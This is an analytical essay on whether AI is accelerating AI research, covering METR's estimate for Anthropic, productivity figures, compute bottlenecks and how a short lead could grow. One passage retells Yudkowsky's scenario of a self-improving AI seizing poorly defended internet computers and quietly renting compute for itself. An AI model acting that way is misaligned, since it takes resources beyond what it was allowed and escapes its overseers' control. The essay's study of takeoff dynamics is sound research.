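METR's best guess is that about 80% of the current speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of AI. If that means 80% of the extra pace, then without AI Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before, and with AI it would be progressing about 1.7 times as fast as it would without it.

The most obvious alternative explanation is computing power. Anthropic uses more of it every year, but it did so before October 2025 too, so the earlier slope already includes steady growth. Only faster growth could make the line steeper, and METR is confident that this was not the cause. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that publishes research and interviews on AI risk, says new staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but cannot explain how long it has lasted. METR thinks causes other than AI were probably important in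 late 2025. But the acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code for hours on its own, which is consistent with an effect of AI.

Outsiders cannot check most of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision, writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. The 80% is an informed opinion from people who saw the data, with no calculation for readers to examine.

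Toby Ord has offered another reading of the test scores, which are public. Claude Mythos, a model from spring 2026, came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Ord calculates that, after allowing for this jump, the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the main part of its reasoning that Anthropic had left in.

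Newer models also provide some evidence against Ord's reading. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could show a single step at Mythos with no other change of pace. But he argues that the unreleased models rule this out because they continue the steeper line. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published with an earlier model, to 1.9. The extra models make it harder to attribute the whole change to one large training run, though there are only three of them.

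Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its models may have been less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. Karthik Tadepalli, the economist who estimated r at 1.07, expected to cast doubt on METR's conclusion, but was convinced after checking it against public data.

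The index favours tasks that a computer can grade, so it may overstate progress on messier work. It may also miss some progress. Claude's scores on mathematics tests have not been rising much faster than before, even though AI is now solving mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of published safety commitments, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason. In August 2026 Anthropic reported a speed-up of less than a factor of two. METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers and said that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research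 group says*. Anthropic said in a later filing for its stock-market listing that it had crossed the threshold.

### What the companies' own figures measure

AI companies also publish figures on how much of their work AI does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, has the fullest set.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of newly merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits before February 2025 | Over 80% in May 2026 | Much of the code may matter little |
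| Code merged per engineer per day | The 2024 level | 8 times as much in spring 2026 | Counts lines, whatever their quality |
| Speed-up of a small AI training program | About 3 times in May 2025 | About 52 times in April 2026 | People set the goal and the test in advance |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26% in late 2025 | 76% in May 2026 | Another copy of Claude judges success |
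| How often Claude's next research step beats the researcher's | 51% in November 2025 | 64% in April 2026 | Covers only 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour |

The training-program test is the clearest sign of superhuman ability, since a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. However, it has the least to do with deciding what to research. The test of next steps is more relevant to that, but Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the human's choice could have been better, so 64% does not mean that Claude has better judgement than its researchers.

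By August, Claude was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research work from start to finish under human supervision, compared with almost none earlier in the year. If people would otherwise have done that quarter themselves, handing it to Claude would let them finish all the work about 1.3 times as fast. The gain would be smaller if Claude was mainly doing low-value jobs that nobody would otherwise have done.

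Researchers disagree about how large a speedup such figures imply. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that merging eight times as much code implies that coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. He assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before, and noted that others at METR disagreed. Anthropic says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain.

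Employees give much higher estimates. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos as they would have without AI. By October, users of the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the whole company.

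Even the fourfold claim is stronger than it sounds. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes one strict interpretation, in which Anthropic's AI would have to be as valuable to the company as having employees who worked without AI but did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The author thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful.

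People can also be wrong about whether AI helps them. In the first half of 2025, METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks and randomly chose whether to allow AI on each one. The programmers believed that AI had shortened their work by 20%, but it had made the work take 19% longer, according to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. AI tools are much better now, so the slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgment is still a good reason to discount the polls.

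OpenAI has published less detail. In July 2026 it advertised that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI's 81-page technical document does not mention this contribution. OpenAI also says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028.

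### Where AI still falls short

Nearly all these measurements involve tasks with a known goal. Kirgis and Kapoor, of Princeton, wanted to test the rest of research, in which someone has to choose hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle a question and notice when an approach has failed. Their team gave an AI agent the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about personas and the other about TabPFN, an AI model that makes predictions from tables of data. The agent had six days, $3,000 to run its underlying model, additional computing power for experiments and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote each original paper then graded the agent's paper as if they were reviewing it for a conference.

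The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and did all the engineering without human help. But both papers clearly failed, scoring 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents began with ideas close to those of the human authors, but rejected them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They asked other AI systems to review their drafts. These reviewers found many of the problems that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They finished with hours left and more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

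Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Even so, the study is small, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. It also tested weaker models than those METR saw inside Anthropic a few months later. The study is good evidence that AI agents could not run such projects alone in the summer of 2026, but weak evidence about whether they can in 2027.

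In an experiment that Anthropic described in April, Claude agents did far better than two human researchers on the open problem of how well a weaker AI can supervise a stronger one. The researchers spent about a week and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best result the strong model could achieve. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, so the agents could always tell whether they were making progress. Their method also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

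In interviews, staff similarly told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. It could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

Anthropic argues that the self-improvement loop does not need AI with good research judgement. Big new ideas arrive years apart, and most progress between them comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If AI does most of that work, people can direct much more of it. The doubling that METR reports partly supports this, since it happened while people were still choosing the direction. But the tasks left to people could become the bottleneck.

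### One-time and compounding gains

A twofold speed-up is far from a hard takeoff. If research stayed twice as fast, a decade of progress would take five years. An intelligence explosion requires the speed-up to keep growing.

In the simple r model, the speed-up from a one-time gain fades. Suppose a laboratory's research effort was already growing 2.4-fold a year, roughly the growth in research staff that Tadepalli used, and new AI tools then double the effort once. Software progress becomes twice as fast at first. But its speed depends on the percentage growth in all the research done so far, which slows as the larger effort adds to that total. After six months, progress is about 1.5 times as fast as before the tools arrived, and after a year it is about 1.3 times as fast.

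If progress stays at twice its old pace for a year and nothing else has changed, AI's contribution has probably grown during that year. This fits METR's finding that AI accounts for a larger share of the acceleration now than it did at the start. But a growing contribution does not prove that the gains compound. A company can also get more help from AI by buying more chips to run it or as its staff learn to use it better, even if AI has not improved AI.

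Compounding gains should eventually bend the trend in AI ability upwards, while a new method that everyone adopts once would leave a straight line with a steeper slope. Epoch AI compared several such curves on four measures of AI ability. Three showed acceleration, and on those three, two separate straight lines predicted unseen data best. The change seemed to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. In a related analysis, Epoch AI dated a 90% acceleration to April 2024, around the time developers turned to such models.

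So the pace of progress has nearly doubled before without AI doing much of the research. Two separate speedups, one from reasoning models and one from AI assistance, could look like the start of continuous acceleration. METR's estimate of 1.9 comes from fitting two straight lines, so it cannot show whether progress has accelerated further within the period covered by the second line. METR does mention evidence that some growth rates have risen further in recent months.

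METR also looked for obstacles that might stop progress over the next 12 months, such as shortages of data, new algorithmic ideas, or computing power for training and experiments. It found no significant ones, but it says it is not confident in this result. Its view changed several times as it received more detailed information.

80,000 Hours describes what would happen if the speed-up kept doubling. Two years' worth of progress took one year this time. The next two years' worth would take six months, then three months, then six weeks, and the endless series would fit into one more year. Ord showed that this kind of asymptote is impossible if generations of AI have a minimum length. So far there has been only one such step at Anthropic, which is not enough to establish the pattern.

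### Cotra's extrapolation

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues in more detail that the speed-up could compound. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. She begins by asking how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if overall progress has doubled.

In Cotra's model, AI's capability depends on training compute multiplied by software efficiency. AI has sped up only software efficiency. If compute and software had contributed equally to progress before, software would now have to advance three times as fast to double the overall rate. If software had contributed twice as much as compute, 2.5 times would be enough. Cotra uses a range of two to three because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

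Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments are about equally important, in a standard economic formula named after Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas:

software progress ∝ √(labour × compute for experiments).

If AI does not increase the compute available for experiments, making software progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so one estimate puts the labour needed at about ten times as much.

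Cotra uses "tenfold labour" to mean that Anthropic's researchers get as much done as if each of them had ten days for every actual day. Hiring ten times as many employees would usually achieve less, because a team of ten rarely does ten times the work of one person. She finds the tenfold figure surprisingly close to the twelvefold gain that employees reported, but the agreement adds little support because METR considered those reports weak.

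The result is sensitive to the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. A threefold software speed-up would need only about five times as much labour if labour had a weight of 70% in the formula, but about 39 times as much if its weight were 30%. Cotra says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower than ten.

She then considers what happens if the process continues. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year.

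Her formula also makes that condition hard to meet. Going from twice the old pace to four times would require software to advance 5.5 to seven times as fast as it originally did, which would take about 30 to 50 times the original labour, even if ideas didn't get harder to find. AI's contribution would have to grow several-fold again for that one doubling. This is possible, because companies can run huge numbers of copies of a model that works well on its own. It is much less likely if AI remains an assistant to people who have to choose the projects and judge the results. The formula also assumes that extra labour can always make up for a shortage of experiments. If some questions can be settled only by running large experiments, the limited supply of chips would slow progress well before it reached superintelligence.

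The METR report nevertheless changed the forecasts of people who had studied the question for years. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. He said he had been seriously wrong, and that the report made superintelligence within one to two years seem much more likely to him. Shlegeris put the chance that AI companies build it within a year at about one in three. The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude does, and projected that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

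## What computing hardware contributes

How fast automated research could go depends partly on the available hardware. AI research uses chips both to run the AI systems that work on a problem and to run the experiments that test ideas. Early writers mostly focused on the first use and expected plentiful hardware to make a takeoff more sudden. Recent critics focus on the second and expect scarce hardware to slow a takeoff down.

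### Sudden access to more machines

Yudkowsky's 2008 post with the two equations also describes an AI running on a thousand processors and improving itself so slowly that it expects the changes it already has in mind to take fifty years. It therefore examines the machine code of operating systems and routers, and takes over the poorly defended computers on the internet. Yudkowsky added that the AI might be able to get more computers legally. It could find a service with almost unlimited demand, rent computers to provide it, and use only half of them to pay the bills, leaving the rest for itself.

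How much an AI gains from more computing power depends on its software. Yudkowsky said he would not fear Cyc, a project to build AI out of hand-written facts and rules, even on a computer the size of the Moon. Humans, by contrast, seem to benefit a lot from brains about three times as large as those of a typical primate of their size. For an AI somewhere between a brute-force chess program and a human, he guessed that 10,000 times the computing power might make self-improvement 10 times as fast.

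That alone would only cut the fifty years to five. If the same relationship held at larger scales, finishing in a month would take about 130 billion times the original computing power. Yudkowsky expected the rest of the speedup to come from feedback. After the gain, each improvement to the code runs on 10,000 times as many machines, so it has a larger effect and should lead to more improvements. He compared this to piling up more uranium. Each collision works as before, but a neutron has more uranium to pass through, so k can rise above 1.

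In the r model, extra chips shorten every doubling of software by the same proportion, but they do not change r, which determines whether each doubling is shorter than the last. More hardware can therefore make an explosion much faster but cannot start one. The uranium comparison fits better if an AI needs some minimum amount of computing power before it can do useful research at all. That is plausible, since larger models have often managed tasks that smaller ones could not.

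Leading projects also have much less computing power to gain than in Yudkowsky's thousand-processor case. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Google holds about 5 million H100-equivalents (a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip), roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute. That puts the total at about 20 million, so a project with a thousand such chips could in principle increase its compute 20,000-fold. But Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was already using 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Even if it took over all the rest, it would have only seven to ten times as much. By Yudkowsky's rule of thumb, a tenfold gain would make self-improvement about 1.8 times as fast.

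Hijacked home computers and routers would add little, because large models need a lot of memory and very fast links between chips. A large company could most easily gain compute for research by diverting it from serving customers. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users, so it could roughly double its research compute by switching off its products, but it would lose revenue that helps pay for the chips.

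### Serial speed

Yudkowsky's second hardware argument was about how quickly a machine can take one step after another. A processor of the time ran at 2 GHz, or two billion steps a second, while a neuron fires perhaps 100 times a second, a difference of 20 million times. The brain therefore has to do a second's work in about 100 consecutive steps. Yudkowsky suspected that it uses its enormous parallelism mostly to make up for this slowness by looking up stored results. If so, a well-designed computer cluster of moderate size might think much faster than a person, even with less total computing power.

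Salamon (2011), writing for the Singularity Institute, made a more modest version of the argument. Biological minds run at a fixed rate, but software can move to faster hardware as soon as somebody builds it. If software is the last part of human-level AI to be developed, the hardware available by then may run the first such AI much faster than a human thinks.

Some of Yudkowsky's readers objected that the two clock rates measure different things. A processor does a small piece of arithmetic in each step, whereas billions of neurons can be active during each step of the brain. A single 2 GHz processor doing one calculation per step would need almost six days to do the estimated 10^15 calculations that the brain does in one second. Matching or exceeding human speed therefore takes many processors working in parallel, so a very fast copy of an AI may use chips that could have run several slower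 copies.

Forecasters now use much smaller speed advantages. In Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), the AI researchers start out thinking 30 times as fast as people. They would do a month's thinking in a day, which would help greatly with planning, writing code or mathematics but would not shorten an experiment that is already running. During a three-month training run, such an AI would have seven and a half years of thinking time and still not know the result. One of Yudkowsky's readers made the same point in 2008, using the Large Hadron Collider as an example and arguing that an AI could think of many hypotheses but would still have to test them.

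### Hardware overhang and copying

Several well-known AI researchers had predicted that processors more powerful than the brain would be cheap within a few decades, and that software with human-level abilities would probably follow within two more decades. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg doubted the prediction about software. In a blog post about their talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg wrote that hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 and that about 20 times as many people worked in computer science, yet machine intelligence had not improved nearly as much. The obstacle might be rare insights that depend on one another. If so, 10,000 people probably can't discover in one year what 1,000 people would discover in ten.

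They then asked how the outcome depends on whether hardware or software is the last piece needed for human-level AI. If it is hardware, the first such AI will need about the largest computer its builders can afford, leaving little capacity for more copies, and progress will be limited by how fast hardware grows. If it is software, hardware will have kept improving long after it was good enough, leaving unused capacity called a hardware overhang. The builders can then run many copies of the first working system at once, or a faster or larger version of it.

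So software optimists should expect an early and fairly gentle takeoff, while pessimists should expect a late and very sharp one. Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that is both late and smooth. He also warned that a sharp takeoff would give the first mover strong advantages and tempt projects to neglect safety.

AI development since 2010 has looked more like the hardware-limited case. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Companies that spend this much do not have decades' worth of chips sitting idle until someone has a new idea. But Sandberg's account of this case leaves out that training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. A company that has spent as much as it could to train a human-level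 AI will therefore own or rent enough chips to run a great many copies as soon as training ends.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, give a simple formula for how many:

number of copies = (efficiency of the software × compute available) ÷ compute needed per copy.

The following example sets the efficiency to 1 and uses figures for OpenAI.

1. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). About half of its compute went to research and training, which gives 870,000 chips.
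2. An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 simple calculations per second at most. If it manages half of that in practice, it does 10^15.
3. If one copy of a human-level AI needs as much computing power as the brain, or 10^15 calculations per second, each chip can run one copy at human speed.

The result is 870,000 artificial researchers, or 29,000 that think 30 times as fast as people. Davidson and Houlden start with almost the same number, 30,000 researchers at that speed, but the match isn't strong evidence for either figure because the third step is little more than a guess. If the first human-level AI needs a thousand times as much computing power as the brain, the same chips will run only 870 copies at human speed, fewer than the number of people such a company employs.

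Newer chips are especially good at running copies of an AI. Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while the peak speed of the same chips grew 2.6-fold, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Much of the difference comes from memory and the links between chips. Nvidia's GB300 chip can do about eight times as much of this work as the older H200. Epoch AI expects the next generation to bring a smaller gain of about 2.2 times. When Epoch AI tested its estimates with a real model, the GB300 did about half as much work as predicted.

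The worked example also gives every research chip to the copies, which leaves them none for running experiments. The formula doesn't account for this.

### Experiments as a bottleneck

Most research compute has gone to experiments. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training of models that it released. But in July 2026 OpenAI said that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, though it did not give the starting share. Tadepalli's model leaves out compute for experiments and training, so his results don't account for a shortage of it.

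Whether such a shortage would stop an intelligence explosion depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments. Researchers with more time can design better tests, start with small models and abandon failures early. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other, while if σ is below 1, they are complements, and whichever is scarce limits progress. In Cotra's square-root formula, σ equals 1.

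The limit is easy to calculate. Let L be research labour and C compute for experiments, both equal to 1 today and equally important. The speed of software progress is then

speed = [½C^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows. With C fixed at 1, the speed can therefore never exceed 2^(−1/ρ).

| σ | ρ | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Speed with unlimited labour |
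|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 times today's | 2 times |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 5 times | 6 times |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 18 times | about 1,000 times |
| 1 | 0 | 32 times | no limit |

Researchers at Epoch AI pointed to an estimate of about 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If researchers and computing hardware could replace each other about as easily in AI research, even an endless supply of superhuman researchers could make software progress only about six times as fast as today. Diminishing returns would then start to slow it.

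Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ in AI research itself, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. If compute can replace researchers, the companies should have responded by buying much more compute per employee. They did, and the estimate of σ was 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes.

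Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption, supposing that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models, rather than just compute. These models have grown so quickly that each such experiment has become more expensive, even relative to pay. Companies nevertheless spent a smaller share of their money on staff, so they were not replacing the costlier experiments with people. With this assumption, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero means that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. An intelligence explosion on fixed hardware would then require software progress to accelerate even with a constant human staff, which they find fairly implausible.

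The data are too limited to show which of the two versions is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and some of the wages come from job advertisements. Whitfill and Wu based their figures for research compute on one press report about OpenAI in 2024, which put it at a third of training compute, and applied that ratio to every company and year. If the ratio were wrong by the same factor throughout, the estimates would not be affected. If it changed much over the decade, both could be wrong, the second one badly. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

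Compute can slow progress substantially even without setting a hard limit. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) consider the case where σ is 1 and compute accounts for two thirds of research input. Doubling AI labour alone then has only a third of the effect of doubling all inputs, and r falls about threefold, to below 1. They propose giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets to measure how much having less compute slows them down. Only AI companies could do this at a realistic scale.

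### Davidson's reply

A few months before Whitfill and Wu's paper, Tom Davidson answered the manufacturing argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He objected to extrapolating so far from factory estimates. The ratio of labour to capital in such studies typically varies about twofold, but the ratio of labour to compute would change by many orders of magnitude in an intelligence explosion. The studies also cover only the effect of hiring more workers, whereas AI researchers would become smarter and faster too. Finally, Davidson found the implied limits on the speed of progress hard to believe. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited labour, he thought a limit below 10 times today's speed was implausible and one below 30 times somewhat implausible.

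Davidson's most important argument is that a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments as software improves. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given ability. This does not help if researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models, because those models grow as well. Davidson replied that the world can run far fewer of these large experiments than it could ten years ago, since the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI chips. If progress depended on these experiments, it should have slowed down, but it has not.

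This is good evidence against the version in which σ is close to zero. It is weaker evidence about a world with fixed hardware, because the total compute available for smaller experiments grew enormously over the same ten years. Small experiments may also miss some of the best ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite research in which algorithms for the main stage of training improved about 1.5-fold a year for small models but 2.5-fold for the largest. If many improvements work only at large scale, finding them requires large-scale tests.

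Davidson concluded that ρ was most likely between −0.2 and 0. In that range, compute would not slow an explosion much at first but could well stop it later. He estimated a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, would grow 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

Cunningham and colleagues avoid estimating σ by asking how much more productive research becomes when AI gains one point on Epoch AI's capabilities index, about the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. By their rough calculation, progress would keep accelerating without more hardware or staff if each point made research at least 15% more productive. The figure since early 2025 has been about 9%, even assuming the fourfold gain from the Anthropic poll is accurate. But they think the gain per point has been rising. Their paper came out in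 September 2026, seven weeks before METR's report on Anthropic.

### Slower loops through chips

If software alone can't sustain an acceleration, AI could still speed up its own progress by designing better chips and making more of them. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three feedback loops. In the first, AI does the work of AI companies' researchers. In the second, it does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, and ASML, a Dutch company that makes the machines for printing chips. In the third, AI and robots also build and run the factories and mine the raw materials.

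| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it would accelerate by itself | Chance together with the earlier loops | Possible gain before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | – | About a trillion-fold |
| Chip technology | Months to adapt factories and print new chips | 65% | 75% | About a million-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | 90% | About 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

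The probabilities are rough guesses and don't account for obstacles such as regulation and war. The guess for chip technology is based on the historical record, in which each doubling of all research inputs produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar. The guess for production is based on the argument that doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build, and that any improvement in their design increases the return further.

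The loops most likely to accelerate are therefore also the slowest. In one scenario that Forethought finds plausible, software and chip design aren't enough to cause an explosion, and one that includes factories begins at about the pace of AI progress between 2020 and 2024. In another, software improves about a thousandfold very quickly and then slows down until chip production catches up. AI might shorten the delays by finding faster ways to build factories. But a hard takeoff would have to come almost entirely from software, the loop least likely to accelerate.

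The slower loops also involve many more participants. In a software explosion, power would go to whoever already had the chips and the best algorithms, possibly a single company. Once progress depends on new kinds of chips, that company needs suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Once it depends on more factories, countries that can build industry and power plants quickly, such as China and the Gulf states, also matter. A single project could hardly drive these slower loops alone, unless its early lead in software was large enough to let it control the suppliers.

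### Who has the chips

Epoch AI's latest company-by-company estimates are for December 2025 and cover everything the developers use for research, training and serving customers.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
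| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The leading AI companies are close to one another in computing capacity. The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have had the most. Worldwide AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Luke Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, OpenAI's lead over Anthropic equaled about four months of growth, and its lead over SpaceXAI about ten. Anthropic has probably narrowed the gap since then, because its spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

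No developer comes close to having most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that all five developers together probably used less than half of it at the end of 2025. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a widely read 2025 scenario, projected that the largest two or three developers would reach shares of 15% to 20%. That would be more concentrated than today but still far from a monopoly.

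Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware from cloud companies. Anthropic's suppliers include Google and SpaceX, whose own AI developers compete with it. An AI company that pulled ahead in software would therefore run, at least at first, on machines that other companies could switch off.

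AI computing power is even more concentrated by country. The United States received about 72% of what manufacturers supplied between 2022 and June 2026, and China less than 10%, according to Epoch AI figures in Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investors' newsletter. The American share was 78% in the first half of 2026. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips that Chinese companies use remotely, but this could be off by a factor of ten. If the estimate is about right, China has 1.6 times as much computing power as OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025. Hardware therefore favours an American winner much more clearly than any one American company. For a single project to have most of the computing power, the American developers would have to merge or their government would have to combine them.

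Early writers imagined a much smaller project. Yudkowsky had in mind a hundred million dollars, which is about what Anthropic now spends on computing every day. A team with a thousand H100s would have less than 1/800 of the chips that OpenAI had for research at the end of 2025. If speed depended only on the number of chips and the efficiency of the software, the team would need software about 870 times as efficient, a lead of almost ten doublings, just to keep pace.

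An unknown team could still win if it discovered a method so much better than everyone else's that a few thousand chips were enough. Sandberg's overhang would then exist after all, in the data centres of companies using worse methods. Well over a third of the world's AI compute is outside the five leading developers, and much of it is for rent. But the team would need to find the money, and to grow quickly it would probably have to rent from one of a handful of companies, several of which are building advanced AI themselves.

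## How a short lead could become a large one

A project's lead is a length of time, but its importance depends on how much more the leader can do than its rivals. If two projects follow the same path and neither learns from the other, a rival 90 days behind will reach the leader's present level in 90 days. The gap in ability between them is therefore whatever the leader has gained in the past 90 days, which is little if progress is slow and a great deal if it is fast.

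### Steady growth

Suppose that capability doubles at regular intervals. The leader has then had more doublings than its rival, and the ratio between them is

leader's capability ÷ rival's capability = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time).

If capability means software efficiency, as in the r model, a ratio of 2 lets the leader run twice as many equally good AI researchers on the same chips.

| Doubling time | Ratio with a 7-day lead | Ratio with a 90-day lead |
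|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.01 | 1.2 |
| 90 days | 1.06 | 2 |
| 30 days | 1.2 | 8 |
| 7 days | 2 | about 7,400 |

If capability doubles once a year, a 90-day lead amounts to a factor of about 1.2. Some companies already have larger advantages over others. OpenAI, for example, had about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that better software doubles the efficiency of AI training every 4.5 months. At that pace, a 90-day lead amounts to a factor of about 1.6.

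If both projects speed up equally, the leader's advantage grows exponentially with their speed. If both improved their software ten times as fast, it would double about every two weeks, and the same 90-day lead would put the leader's software ahead by a factor of roughly 100, even though the rival would still be exactly 90 days behind.

If the doubling time stays constant, a leader with twice its rival's capability will still have twice as much after ten more doublings, so it cannot improve its relative position by waiting. It could still benefit from waiting if some absolute level of capability made a new kind of action possible, as in Yudkowsky's nanotechnology example. The leader would reach that level first, however small its lead.

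### Accelerating growth

If each doubling takes less time than the last, the ratio grows even though the lead in time does not. The simplest example is a curve on which capability is proportional to 1 ÷ (time remaining before the asymptote). The rival's asymptote comes one lead later than the leader's, so the ratio is

(time remaining + lead) ÷ time remaining = 1 + lead ÷ time remaining.

A project with a 90-day lead has twice its rival's capability when it is 90 days from its asymptote, four times at 30 days, and 11 times at 9 days. With a 7-day lead, the ratio is only 1.08 at 90 days but reaches 8 one day before the asymptote. These ratios follow from the shape of the curve, and real growth would depart from that curve at some point before the asymptote.

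The supplement to the paper by Chan and colleagues includes a calculation of progress after full automation, in which the first doubling of software takes 4.5 months and each later one takes about 76% as long as the one before. If a rival starts the same process three months after the leader, the leader's software is about 1.6 times as good as the rival's at that point. It is 2.5 times as good a year after the leader started and 14 times as good after 17 months, so most of the gap opens in the last five months.

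A leader on such a curve gains more by staying ahead quietly than by using its advantage early, when a ratio of 1.6 may not be worth much. Its rivals have reason to act early, because their relative position gets worse every month. But they would find it hard to tell how urgent the situation was, since the gap would look small for most of that time.

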